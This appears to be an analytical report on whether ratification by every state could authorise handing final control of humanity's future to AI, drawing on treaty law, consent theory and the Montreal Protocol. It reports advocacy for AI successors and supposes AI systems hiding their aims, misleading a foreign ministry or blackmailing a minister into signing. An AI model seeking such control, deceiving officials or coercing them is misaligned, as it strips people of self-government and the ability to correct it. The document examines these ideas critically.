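# Unanimous State Consent and Universal Treaty Ratification as Authority for Handing the Future to AI

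## What it would mean for every state to agree to hand the future to AI

In the debate over advanced AI, a handover is a deliberate transfer of final control over humanity's future from people to AI systems. For years the idea interested mainly science fiction writers and a small circle of technologists. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue about it in public, which raises the question of who would have to agree before any handover. States are an obvious answer because they already make global rules by treaty, and occasionally every state joins the same one, as with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

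Suppose diplomats draft a treaty that gives certain AI systems final authority over war, law, the use of resources and the building of further AI, and leaves no human institution with the power to overrule them. All 193 members of the United Nations ratify it. What would that agreement justify?

Agreement by every state would give the handover some legitimacy. No government could complain afterwards that the others had imposed the arrangement on it, and each would owe the rest what it had promised. No AI company or single government could claim as much for its own decision. But 193 ratifications would not show that the AI systems were wise or safe. They would show that governments had consented, including some that hold no real elections, but not that future generations had. These limits matter because this is a species-level choice. It would affect all of humanity, including people not yet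 born, and nobody could easily undo it.

### Delegation, surrender, replacement

People use the word "handover" for at least three different things, and a treaty text could blur them.

The mildest version is delegation, in which AI systems make high-stakes decisions and humans keep the power to take those decisions back. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that someone can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A parliament that let an AI system run the central bank would give up many decisions about interest rates, but it could still change the bank's mandate or switch the system off. Strictly speaking, it would not have transferred final control, though both sides of the debate tend to call this a handover too.

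Permanent surrender goes further. Humans survive, perhaps in great comfort, but can no longer change course. Chin and colleagues describe this as losing the ability to reset their goals. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work they discuss, uses "disenfranchisement" for AI systems playing the key role in determining humanity's future. He separates it from domination, where the systems actively exercise power over people, and from incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want, so a population could be thoroughly disenfranchised without ever feeling oppressed.

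Handing the future to AI could also mean replacement, in which AI systems carry on and humans do not. Supporters and critics both use the term successionism for the view that this would be acceptable, or even good.

A treaty can easily distinguish delegation from surrender, but in practice the difference depends on whether anyone could still revoke the AI's power, and that ability may decay without any amendment to the text. A clause letting humans resume control after a vote is of little use if AI systems by then run the courts that would enforce it, the armies that would back it and the networks people would use to organise the vote. A state might therefore ratify what it believed was a delegation and find thirty years later that it could not take the power back.

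### Who is for it and who is against

The best-known advocate of replacement is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who argues for building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take over from us. In *Joscha Bach*, a podcast episode with the cognitive scientist, Faggella describes the series as a search for the posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, which drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He argued there that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity only carries it for now, and that if AI can carry it further we should let it. One researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, since human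 writing had trained the machines. The article includes the reply that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), published in June 2026 on the site of the research organisation Forethought, makes a more careful case, for something short of replacement. It argues that AI systems could come to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed of decision, and that they should then make nearly all the decisions that matter most. It reasons that every past society committed grave moral wrongs without noticing, and that ours is unlikely to be the exception. It also argues that taking advice from wise machines while keeping a human veto would not be enough, just as a beginner's veto would not improve Magnus Carlsen's chess. The essay would require the AI systems to be aligned (free of hidden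 motives of their own), good at philosophy, unwilling to lock in their present values, coherent, far more intelligent than people, and tested first on decisions with lower stakes.

All six conditions concern the machines rather than whose agreement a handover would need. The essay comes closest to that question when it suggests a few safeguards against power grabs, such as an international project to build the AI systems, or a rule that rival companies' models must converge on a plan before governments let go. It also describes a bargain in which several actors, each sure of being morally right, agree to let AI decide because each expects the AI to reach its own conclusions. This should worry anyone who puts much weight on unanimity, because if all 193 governments ratified for that reason, many of them would be wrong about what they had agreed to.

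Most of the industry's leaders reject handover when asked in public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had come to think humanity should in many cases pass authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding the view the report had linked to him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects the denial, inferring support for handover from Amodei's writings and his colleagues' plainer statements. Williams adds that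 the general public strongly opposes handover.

In a post that Castro quotes, Amodei wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". This wording concerns procedure as much as outcomes, and a handover to AI could be legitimate yet still end self-determination. A treaty ratified by every state would probably answer the objection that nobody authorised the handover. But no procedure could answer the objection that people would stop governing themselves, because a more effective procedure would only end their self-government more completely.

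Teslo (2026) makes the procedural complaint most directly in *Handing over humanity*. After three weeks in San Francisco, where people building AI spoke of rule by a benevolent machine as one of the better outcomes, Teslo found it hard to see where the plan allowed for the consent of most of humanity.

### Good for us, theirs to decide, binding on the rest

This debate involves three questions, and answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. Would a handover be good? Does whoever makes the choice have the right to make it? Must everyone else accept it?

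Whether a decision is wise and whether someone has the right to make it are separate questions. A surgeon may be correct that an operation would save a patient but have no right to perform it if the patient refuses, and a couple may have every right to marry even if the marriage is a terrible mistake. Bentham's Bulldog comes close to denying that there is a separate question about rights, finding it plausible that democratic participation matters only for the quality of the decisions it produces. The essay then argues that if future digital minds outnumber humans by billions to one, and AI rule would serve them better, the loss of a human's vote matters very little. On that view, a ratified treaty is at most evidence about whether the handover is wise.

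The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* explains that international law, by recognising a right of self-determination, accepted that people prefer their own bad rulers to foreigners, even foreigners with some claim to greater competence. Advocates of handing the future to AI also claim that it is more competent.

Whether others must accept the choice depends on what "accept" means. Legitimacy can be a matter of fact, the degree to which people comply. In the moral sense, it often means a right to rule: those under the authority have a duty to obey regardless of what any particular order says, though other duties can outweigh it. Some philosophers, including Allen Buchanan, set a lower standard for international institutions, requiring only good reasons to support them or leave them alone. An ordinary treaty can rely on something like the force of a promise,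 because the parties can read what they are promising. A handover treaty would need more than that, the right to rule in its strongest form, because the governments that ratified it would be committing people to obey directives that no one had yet written, from systems that no one could replace.

The idea that universal ratification could confer a right to hand the future to AI draws on arguments made for other purposes. Legal theorists hold that a state's consent binds it, ozone diplomacy showed that every state can join one treaty, and critics such as Teslo demand consent. Proposals for making decisions on behalf of the world often require less than unanimity, or a different kind of approval. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sketched a world legislature whose laws would need majorities of the UN General Assembly, of the populations its members represent, of the Security Council, and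 of the Council's permanent members. Buchanan and Russell Powell argued that when accepting international law would substantially change a democracy's constitution or reduce its self-government, there is a strong presumption in favour of public deliberation and a popular choice. That presumption would seem to apply to handing the future to AI, which may reduce self-government more than any other decision could.

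### How states make a treaty

Most of the rules for making treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Delegates negotiate a draft and then adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state to it. At a large conference, adoption requires two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. States then sign the treaty. In most large treaties, a state that signs declares that it intends to ratify, and in the meantime it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

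A state that has signed a treaty commits itself to it by ratifying it. The government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires (in the United States, the votes of two thirds of the senators present), then formally notifies the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding. A state that missed the signing can usually accede later, with the same effect. Ratification may come years after signature, and sometimes it never does. The United States signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 but has not ratified it.

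The last step is entry into force, when the treaty begins to bind the states that have accepted it. The drafters choose the trigger, most often a fixed number of ratifications, so a treaty can operate for decades among only some of the world's states. If every state does ratify, that usually happens long after the treaty has taken effect. The imagined handover treaty would need a much rarer clause that postponed any transfer of control until every state had ratified. Without that clause, fifty or sixty governments could put the treaty into effect, and everyone else would have to live with the consequences.

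Diplomats also speak of "consensus", which means that nobody formally objects to a proposal. It is easily mistaken for unanimity, which requires every member to agree. Under consensus, a delegation that dislikes the text, has no instructions, or does not want to annoy a large neighbour can keep quiet, and the chair will declare the text adopted. A determined state can still block consensus by objecting. Iran, North Korea and Syria did so in March 2013 at the conference that was meant to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote within days.

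Universal ratification requires more of states than consensus does, because each state must act separately, after following its own domestic procedure. However, it does not show that all states agreed at the same time, since the first government to ratify may have lost office years before the last one ratifies.

### Permission and prohibition

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. If 192 states ratified the handover treaty and one did not, that state would have no legal duty to obey the AI systems, but their actions would still affect it. This gap between a treaty's legal reach and its practical effects is the best reason to seek every state's consent, and it is much wider here than for a treaty on postal rates.

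Dworkin thought the moral position was less clear-cut than the legal one. He held that when many states, with a large share of the world's people, have agreed on a code of practice, the others have at least a provisional duty to join, provided that wider adoption would make both the joining state and the international order more legitimate. A handover might not meet that condition. Dworkin saw giving people some role in their own government as one way to improve legitimacy, and a handover would take most of that role away.

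The treaty discussed so far is an authorising treaty, which would permit a handover. A prohibiting treaty would forbid a handover or the AI development that leads to one. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 to halt or restrict the most advanced AI are of this second kind. Requiring universal ratification would let any one state block either kind of treaty, which would stop a handover from gaining approval in the first case and a ban from taking effect in the second.

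The absence of approval also stops very little. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, so a state may generally do what no rule forbids. Some rules bind states without a treaty, including customary law and jus cogens, the small class of norms (such as the ban on genocide) that no treaty can set aside. Replacing humanity by force would violate several of these rules. But no general rule of international law requires a government to ask the other 192 before it builds a very capable AI system and lets it take over one ministry after another.

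Universal consent can therefore work as a test only if states first prohibit handovers and allow an exception only under a treaty that all of them ratify. Under Article 34, the prohibition would not bind states that had not agreed to it. There may also be no dramatic moment for anyone to veto. Bentham's Bulldog expects that a handover might happen gradually, much as one generation takes over from another, with a few discrete decisions along the way, such as granting AI systems political rights or control of the legal system. Those are matters of domestic law, so every government could pass the necessary statutes one at a time, for its own reasons, without anyone proposing a treaty.

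## Why a state's consent might confer authority, and when it is valid

Asking every state to ratify a handover makes sense only if a state's agreement carries some authority. Lawyers who think it does often start from the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, in the Aegean. The Turkish ship sank, and eight people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law entitling it to try him. Turkey answered that it could try him unless a rule forbade it.

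The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey, and its judgment is the source of the principle that a state may generally do what no rule forbids. The court reasoned that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will", which states express in treaties and in generally accepted customs. People who cite the judgment for this freedom tend to overlook the "first and foremost restriction" that the court described next, which is that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a custom or a treaty permits it. That restriction matters more for a handover, because AI systems with final authority over war and resources would exercise power in every country. On the court's reasoning, a government free to put its own ministries under such systems could not put Bolivia's under them unless Bolivia agreed.

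However, consent alone cannot explain why treaties bind states. Treaties bind because of a rule that agreements must be kept, and states cannot have created that rule by agreeing to it, since their agreement would not have bound them until the rule existed. Even so, Lefkowitz (2023) observes in *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law* that it is still widely believed that consent is central to international law's legitimacy. That belief needs a moral argument to support it, and philosophers have offered at least two.

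### Locke's argument, moved from people to states

John Locke held that adults are naturally free and equal, so nobody may rule them without their consent. *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (Dietrich, 2014) develops this view from Locke's distinction between political and parental authority. Parents may decide for small children, who cannot yet decide for themselves, but a government does not gain the right to rule adults just because it would serve their interests. Much of the case for handing the future to AI resembles the case for parental authority, in that the systems would know better and we would be better off. A Lockean can accept both claims as reasons to consent and still insist that people must be asked first.

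Hardly anyone has agreed to the state they live in, which is a problem for Locke's theory. People are born into a state, and leaving is difficult or impossible. Most political philosophers have therefore rejected actual consent as the basis of a government's authority over its citizens.

In *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, Lister (2011) argues that cooperation among states differs enough from domestic cooperation for actual consent to be both possible and appropriate. This seems plausible because there are fewer than two hundred states, they employ lawyers to read what they sign, and they record their acceptance. A state that declines a treaty can also usually carry on under its own laws, whereas a person who declines a government's authority has to emigrate. Lister thinks consent legitimates much of international law, but that enforcing jus cogens norms, narrowly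 understood, does not require it.

A country that refuses a fisheries treaty keeps its own fisheries law, but if a handover to AI goes ahead everywhere else, a country that refused it may soon have very little control over its own affairs. Lister's argument therefore applies to a treaty authorising a handover only if the treaty delays any transfer of control until every state has ratified, because only then does refusing leave a state's position unchanged.

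### Equality among peoples who disagree

*State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (Besson 2016) defends consent but denies that it gives international law its authority. Besson follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who pointed out that people can consent to do wrong, so consent alone cannot make an instruction a good reason to act. On her account, international law earns its authority mainly by helping states act together when they reasonably disagree about what to do. States then have a duty to comply, but a democratic state's refusal to consent counts as an exception to that duty.

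The case for the exception rests on equality. Democracies settle disagreements by majority vote because each citizen counts equally. Besson thinks states have no comparable equality, because Iceland and India are not equals in the way two citizens are, and the world's people do not yet share the equal stakes that a global democracy would need. But states are still the main institutions through which people can hold power to account. Requiring each state's consent therefore protects the equal voice that citizens have at home and lets small states resist large ones. Besson (2017), in *Law Beyond the State*, adds that a state can escape even a custom by objecting openly and persistently while the custom is forming.

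On Besson's view, 193 ratifications would show that no people had opted out, but they would not themselves give AI systems a right to rule. That authority would have to come from something else, presumably from how well the systems helped people act together. Besson also takes from Raz the idea that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which is why a state may refuse even a useful law. If any matter is of that kind, the choice of who will rule from now on surely is. She also understands sovereignty as autonomy in a demanding sense, so a state can consent, as a sovereign, only to things that enhance its autonomy. A revocable delegation to AI might pass that test, but it is hard to see how a permanent surrender could.

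### Pavel's objection

Lister and Besson both assume that a right to refuse protects something valuable. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, agrees that it is valuable but doubts that a right to refuse protects it.

She argues that a person's autonomy matters in itself, while a state's matters because of what it secures for citizens: their rights, public goods such as clean air, and their ability to govern themselves. States have no interests apart from those of their citizens. Defenders of consent then argue that each government is the best judge of which rules suit its own people, so outsiders should not be able to impose rules on it.

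Pavel replies that a state's autonomy also depends on how other states behave. If every state is free to refuse every rule, each is exposed to whatever the others choose to do. She draws on Immanuel Kant's account of life without public authority, in which people have rights but disagree about where those rights end, the strong impose their own reading, and nobody can be sure that others will return their restraint. States without common rules have the same problems. During a dispute with Spain and Portugal over turbot stocks, for instance, Canada removed fishery conservation measures from the cases it would let the International Court of Justice hear. Two days later it adopted a law allowing it to board Spanish and Portuguese boats in international waters. By using its right to withhold consent, Canada denied Spain the chance of an impartial ruling on Spain's own rights. The Philippines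 left the International Criminal Court as the court began to investigate killings in President Duterte's drug war. The freedom to withdraw is supposed to be justified by the interests of a state's citizens, but in this case it shielded a leader from them.

Pavel concludes that sovereignty needs some rules that no state can opt out of. She proposes a revised Vienna Convention that would still require consent on most subjects but use majority or supermajority voting for others, including climate change, the use of force and the compulsory settlement of disputes. The convention would at first bind only the states that accepted it, and later bind all states as customary international law.

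Pavel expressly leaves aside whether consent makes international law legitimate, so her argument does not show that a handover could do without consent. But it suggests that refusing a ban and refusing a handover deserve different treatment. A state that refuses to join a ban on AI capable of taking control of everyone exposes other people to harm, so by Pavel's reasoning, its refusal deserves little protection. When a state refuses to live under AI rule, however, it is defending its citizens' self-government, which is a large part of what makes its autonomy valuable. Advocates of handover would say that such a state also harms others by keeping them from a better-run world, but this complaint is much weaker because the others would still govern themselves.

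Lister and Besson can reply to Pavel that neither of them defends an unlimited right to refuse. According to Pavel, Lister would delay any withdrawal from an international court by six months to a year, so that a state could not leave just as a judgment approached. Pavel answers that governments can plan their violations further ahead than that. Besson holds that states have a moral duty to coordinate before the question of consent comes up, and that no state may escape absolute duties, such as the ban on torture, by refusing consent.

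They could also ask what a small state would get in return for its veto. Pavel concedes that majority voting reproduces existing inequalities of power unless states' basic rights are already secure. Those rights are not secure now, so a small state would give up a protection it has for one it has only been promised. Pavel calls the veto's protection a mirage, because powerful states can push weak ones into agreeing. But that seems a reason to set stricter standards for valid consent, and a poor reason to let other governments vote on who will permanently rule a country.

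### Waivers, promises and powers

Consent can have several effects. A homeowner who lets a neighbour cross her garden waives a complaint about trespass. If she promises to mend the fence, she takes on a known obligation. If she signs a power of attorney, she lets someone else make decisions for her that neither of them can yet foresee.

A government waives a claim by consent when it lets foreign aircraft use its airspace, and it takes on an obligation when it agrees to phase out a chemical. States also confer powers by consent. Members of the United Nations have agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Pavel notes that the parties to the Montreal Protocol settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

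Ratification by every state could easily supply the waiver and the obligations that a handover needs. But a handover also requires a power to rule that is far wider than any that states have conferred before. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can outvote one another only on substances that damage the ozone layer, and a party that dislikes the results can leave.

A contract is a poor way to create a power that large. Suppose someone promises to do whatever a friend says, and the friend then asks for something terrible. The promise does not make the request right, and the broader the promise, the less we can infer from it about whether any particular order deserves obedience. Raz's point about consenting to do wrong applies most strongly to a promise without limits.

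A treaty is an agreement among states, so unless the law changed, the AI systems would not be parties to it and would owe nothing under it. Thomas Hobbes described this arrangement in *Leviathan*, where the subjects agree with one another to obey a sovereign who promises them nothing. John Locke thought that people who did this would be protecting themselves from polecats and foxes by letting lions eat them. Drafters could write duties for the AI systems into the treaty, but the usual remedy for a serious breach by one party is for the others to suspend or end the treaty, and they could not do that after a permanent surrender.

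### When a state's consent does not count

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists a few defects that invalidate a state's consent, including error. A state can withdraw its consent if it was wrong about a fact or situation that it assumed existed when it made the treaty and that was an essential basis for its agreement. Mistaken forecasts do not qualify. A government that ratified a handover because it believed the AI systems had no hidden aims could at least argue that it was wrong about an existing fact. But a state cannot plead error if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible mistake. People have publicly warned for years that AI systems might conceal their aims, so probably every government is already on notice.

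Fraud and the corruption of a state's representative also invalidate consent, but only if another negotiating state is responsible. If a company falsified its safety tests, or an AI system misled a foreign ministry, the articles on fraud and corruption would not apply unless such a state was responsible for the deception. The diplomats who wrote these articles in the 1960s had little reason to expect that a private company might have more at stake in a treaty than most of the countries signing it.

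The article on coercing a representative is broader because it covers acts or threats against the person, whoever makes them. If a company or an AI system blackmailed a minister into signing, the signature would have no legal effect. A speaker in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 826th meeting* (1966) said coercion is worse than fraud because it is "an open, outright threat" that stops the victim from expressing any will of their own.

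Finally, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. According to Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, coercion did not affect a treaty's validity before the First World War, and European powers used threats of invasion to obtain more than a hundred treaty ports along the Chinese coast. Jurists defended the old rule as necessary because a victor who could not rely on a peace treaty would have every reason to keep fighting until the enemy was destroyed. Opinion changed after the Paris Peace Pact of 1928 outlawed war. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League of Nations told its members not to recognise treaties obtained by such means. The Munich Agreement of 1938, which took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia under threat of invasion and failed to prevent a war, removed most of the remaining doubt. Opinio Juris' *Bombs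 for Bargains* (2026) considers whether the rule would void a treaty that Iran concluded under military attack, a naval blockade and explicit threats.

A state can choose whether to challenge its own consent on grounds of error, fraud or corruption, but it loses that right if it learns the facts and goes along with the treaty anyway. Consent obtained by coercion is void whatever the state does later. In most large treaties, one invalid ratification removes only that state, and the treaty continues among the other parties. A handover treaty that required all 193 ratifications would be more fragile, because one bribed minister could mean that the condition for transferring control had never been met.

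It would matter a great deal when the bribe came to light. The Convention lets states require one another to restore, as far as possible, the position they would have been in without the void treaty, but this would not help if AI systems already controlled the means of restoring that position. No court has automatic power to hear the complaint, either. Disputes over jus cogens can go to the International Court of Justice, while other disputes about validity go to conciliation. Pavel lists China, Russia, Cuba and Saudi Arabia among the states that have entered reservations even to these procedures.

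### Trade threats and the TRIPS agreement

Economic pressure is not among the listed grounds for voiding a treaty. States generally understand the Charter's ban on force to mean armed force, and some of the lawyers who drafted the rule on coercion feared a looser wording. A speaker in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 827th meeting* (1966) compared one open-ended wording to "signing a blank cheque", because shifting political majorities would decide what it meant and no impartial body existed to apply it. The worry was reasonable, because in nearly every negotiation one side withholds something another wants. If that were enough to void a treaty, governments could escape most of their unwelcome commitments by pleading hardship. The diplomats at Vienna dealt with economic pressure separately, in the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties' *Declaration on the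 Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns such pressure but does not make any treaty void.

The TRIPS agreement on intellectual property is a good test of whether the law draws this line in the right place. Governments concluded it in 1994 as part of the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and no state could join the WTO without accepting it. Members had to grant patents lasting at least twenty years, including on medicines, which India had until then refused to patent as products. Pavel reports that the United States threatened Brazil, India and other countries with reduced access to its market if they did not agree to the new rules. They agreed, and their consent is valid under the Vienna Convention.

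That result has some merit. Brazil and India gained the WTO's guarantees of market access and a tribunal in which to enforce them. States also often consent to rules they do not want, which is the distinction behind the title of Pellet's *Consenting Is Not Willing*. Pavel thinks that most legal systems would treat the American threats as invalidating consent. This probably overstates the protection that ordinary contract law gives, since courts let businesses drive very hard bargains. But courts do sometimes intervene when a threat was illegitimate and the victim had no practical alternative, and staying outside the world trading system was hardly an alternative for a poor country that depended on exports.

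Consent of this quality may be enough to create an obligation about patents. Governments could also revisit the terms, and in 2001 WTO members declared that TRIPS should not stop them from protecting public health. Consent to a handover would need to be much better, because it would confer far more power and could not be revisited. Yet the same kind of pressure would be easy to apply. A few countries and companies control most of the advanced chips and the strongest AI models. If a country's hospitals, banks and air defences depended on them, its suppliers could tell the government to ratify or lose access. This would require no force or bribery, so all 193 states could ratify on those terms without breaching the Convention, and the treaty would be legally sound. It would still be poor evidence that the AI systems had a right to rule, because a government does not confer authority by giving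 in when refusal would be ruinous.

### Could governments know what they were accepting?

Besson holds that a state's consent must be informed as well as free and fair. The Vienna Convention has no general requirement that consent be informed, only narrow rules on error and fraud. The standard is higher in medicine, where a patient should understand before an operation what the surgeon will do, what might go wrong and what the alternatives are.

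Governments often accept treaties whose effects they cannot fully foresee. The states that founded the United Nations could not have predicted every resolution the Security Council would pass. That ignorance is tolerable when a treaty grants limited power or when members can change it later. Permanent surrender to AI would be unlimited and final, so governments would need to understand it unusually well before they agreed. They would have to know what aims the systems had, whether those aims would survive as the systems designed their own successors, and which options people would be giving up. Methods for checking an AI system's aims are still imperfect, and a system with hidden aims would have a strong incentive to pass the check.

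An advocate could reply that ministers rarely understand the science behind the treaties they sign. Few of those who approved the Montreal Protocol could have explained the chemistry of the stratosphere, yet nobody thinks their consent was invalid. Besson answers the problem of expertise by proposing that states set the aims and principles through formal law, let experts work within them, and keep ultimate control. That arrangement works for ozone, but it cannot work for permanent surrender, because the treaty would give away the power to set aims.

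The advice governments received would also be suspect. The companies that build the systems know the most about them and might gain the most from ratification. By the time anyone proposed a handover, the most capable adviser available to a government might well be the AI system that was going to take over. Asking it whether to ratify would be like asking the only bidder for a contract to assess its own bid. It might answer honestly, but if ministers could not follow its reasoning well enough to reject it, they would need independent grounds for trusting it.

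Bentham's Bulldog would require AI systems to build a good track record on lower-stakes decisions first. This would be better than nothing, but people could still switch the systems off during that period, so good behaviour then is weaker evidence about what a system will do when nobody can stop it.

The number of ratifications could also overstate how many states had judged the question independently. Many governments have no specialists who could evaluate a frontier AI system. If officials in 150 capitals consulted the same few models, 193 states might ratify the treaty on the basis of only a handful of independent judgements. A flaw that those models shared would then affect nearly every state's decision. Consulting rival companies' models would help if they made different mistakes, but developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

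Drafters could fix part of this by extending the rules on fraud and corruption to companies and AI systems, giving a court time to hear complaints before any transfer of control, and paying for poorer states to hire advisers with no stake in the outcome. These measures would make it harder to deceive a government, but a minister still could not check the reasoning of a system far more capable than any adviser the government could hire.

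## How the Montreal Protocol came to be ratified by every state

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that every state can join the same treaty. Governments opened it for signature on 16 September 1987, and the last state still outside it announced its ratification exactly twenty-two years later. For most of that time, the treaty was in force and its members were trying to get the remaining states to join.

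### Twenty-two years of ratifications

The treaty deals with chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) traces concern about CFCs to 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland suggested that they could reach the stratosphere and release chlorine there. In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to cooperate on research but promised no cuts. British scientists confirmed a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the same year. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol committed industrialised countries to freeze and then halve their production and use of five CFCs.

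The Protocol had 46 signatures by the time signing closed in September 1988, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Many countries joined much later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* dates Algeria's accession to 1992, Albania's to 1999, Afghanistan's to 2004 and Andorra's to January 2009. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, announced in *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009) that Timor-Leste, independent only since 2002, had become the 196th and last party in September 2009.

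The parties have amended the Protocol five times, and states must ratify each amendment separately. The first four amendments, named after London, Copenhagen, Montreal and Beijing, date from 1990 to 1999. All four had 197 parties once Mauritania ratified the Beijing Amendment on 4 December 2014, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014).

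Universal membership can lapse when new states appear. South Sudan, for example, became independent in 2011 and had to join the Protocol in its own right. The Protocol now has 198 parties, more than the UN's 193 members, because the total includes the European Union and a few non-members such as the Holy See. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) counted only 197 for the four older amendments. A new state can decide whether to join an ozone treaty, but one founded after a permanent handover to AI would have no choice about the handover.

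Not every party has ratified the fifth amendment. Delegates adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but trap a lot of heat. It had 163 parties in November 2024, when the Ozone Secretariat was aiming for universal ratification by the parties' meeting of November 2026. A year later it had 169, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). The 2026 meeting passed without universal ratification, and on 18 November the news service allAfrica, in *Rwanda* (2026), reported a total of 176 out of 198.

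Timor-Leste is among the 22 states that have not yet ratified the Kigali Amendment, along with Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iran, Qatar, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen. Several of these governments are fighting wars or struggling to run their countries, so their failure to ratify is weak evidence that they object to the amendment. The amendment has worked without them. It needed only 20 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in 2019, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

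### What brought states in

The first states to ratify a treaty like this one take on costs while their competitors wait. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) dealt with this through its rule on entry into force. It needed only eleven ratifications, at a time when the UN had 159 members, but the ratifying states had to account for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. The largest users, acting together, could therefore have delayed the treaty, while most other governments could neither delay it nor bring it into force on their own. Their membership mattered mainly for the future, since their own use of CFCs was likely to grow and factories might move to countries outside the treaty.

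Article 4 gave countries an economic reason to join by restricting trade with non-parties. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. Parties also drew up a list of products containing these chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, and each party would stop importing those products from non-parties unless it had objected to the list. Parties were to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and to offer no new aid or credit for such exports. A country outside the treaty therefore had fewer places to buy CFCs and fewer customers for its refrigerators, and each new ratification reduced both.

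The same article puts pressure on states that join the Protocol but do not ratify its amendments, because a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a "State not party" for that chemical. The ban on trading HFCs with such states does not begin until 2033, which may help explain why some governments have been slow to ratify the Kigali Amendment.

The protocol's trade restrictions are a form of economic pressure, but a milder one than the American threats behind the TRIPS agreement. They cover only the chemicals, goods made with them and the means of producing them. A state can also escape the main trade bans without ratifying if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has reported its data.

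Developing countries objected, fairly, to the original plan because industrialised countries had emitted almost all the CFCs in the atmosphere and now wanted to restrict them just as poorer countries were starting to buy refrigerators. Article 5 therefore let developing countries delay the controls by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the originally controlled chemicals per person a year. In the meantime, they could increase their use up to that limit. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, this grace period was necessary to get them to join.

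The delay for developing countries ended on fixed dates, so a country that joined late got less of it. Under Article 17, a latecomer immediately takes on every obligation that already applies to comparable parties. The Protocol took effect for Timor-Leste on 16 December 2009, about two weeks before developing countries had to stop using CFCs almost entirely. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/24*, the other parties recognised the difficulties this caused.

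Developing countries needed money for new factories as well as extra time. At their London meeting in 1990, the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' additional costs of complying. Industrialised countries finance it according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. After the parties agreed on the fund, China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. By October 2025 the fund had supported more than 10,000 projects worth over $4.2 billion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

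Donors have recently become harder to persuade. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. Australia and the United States had argued in July that the previous round provided far more than developing countries needed.

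The size of the fund also has legal consequences. Article 5 recognises that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology promised to them. If one of them cannot comply because that help is inadequate, it can notify the Secretariat, and the other parties may not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. This gives poorer states some protection if richer states do not pay what they agreed to.

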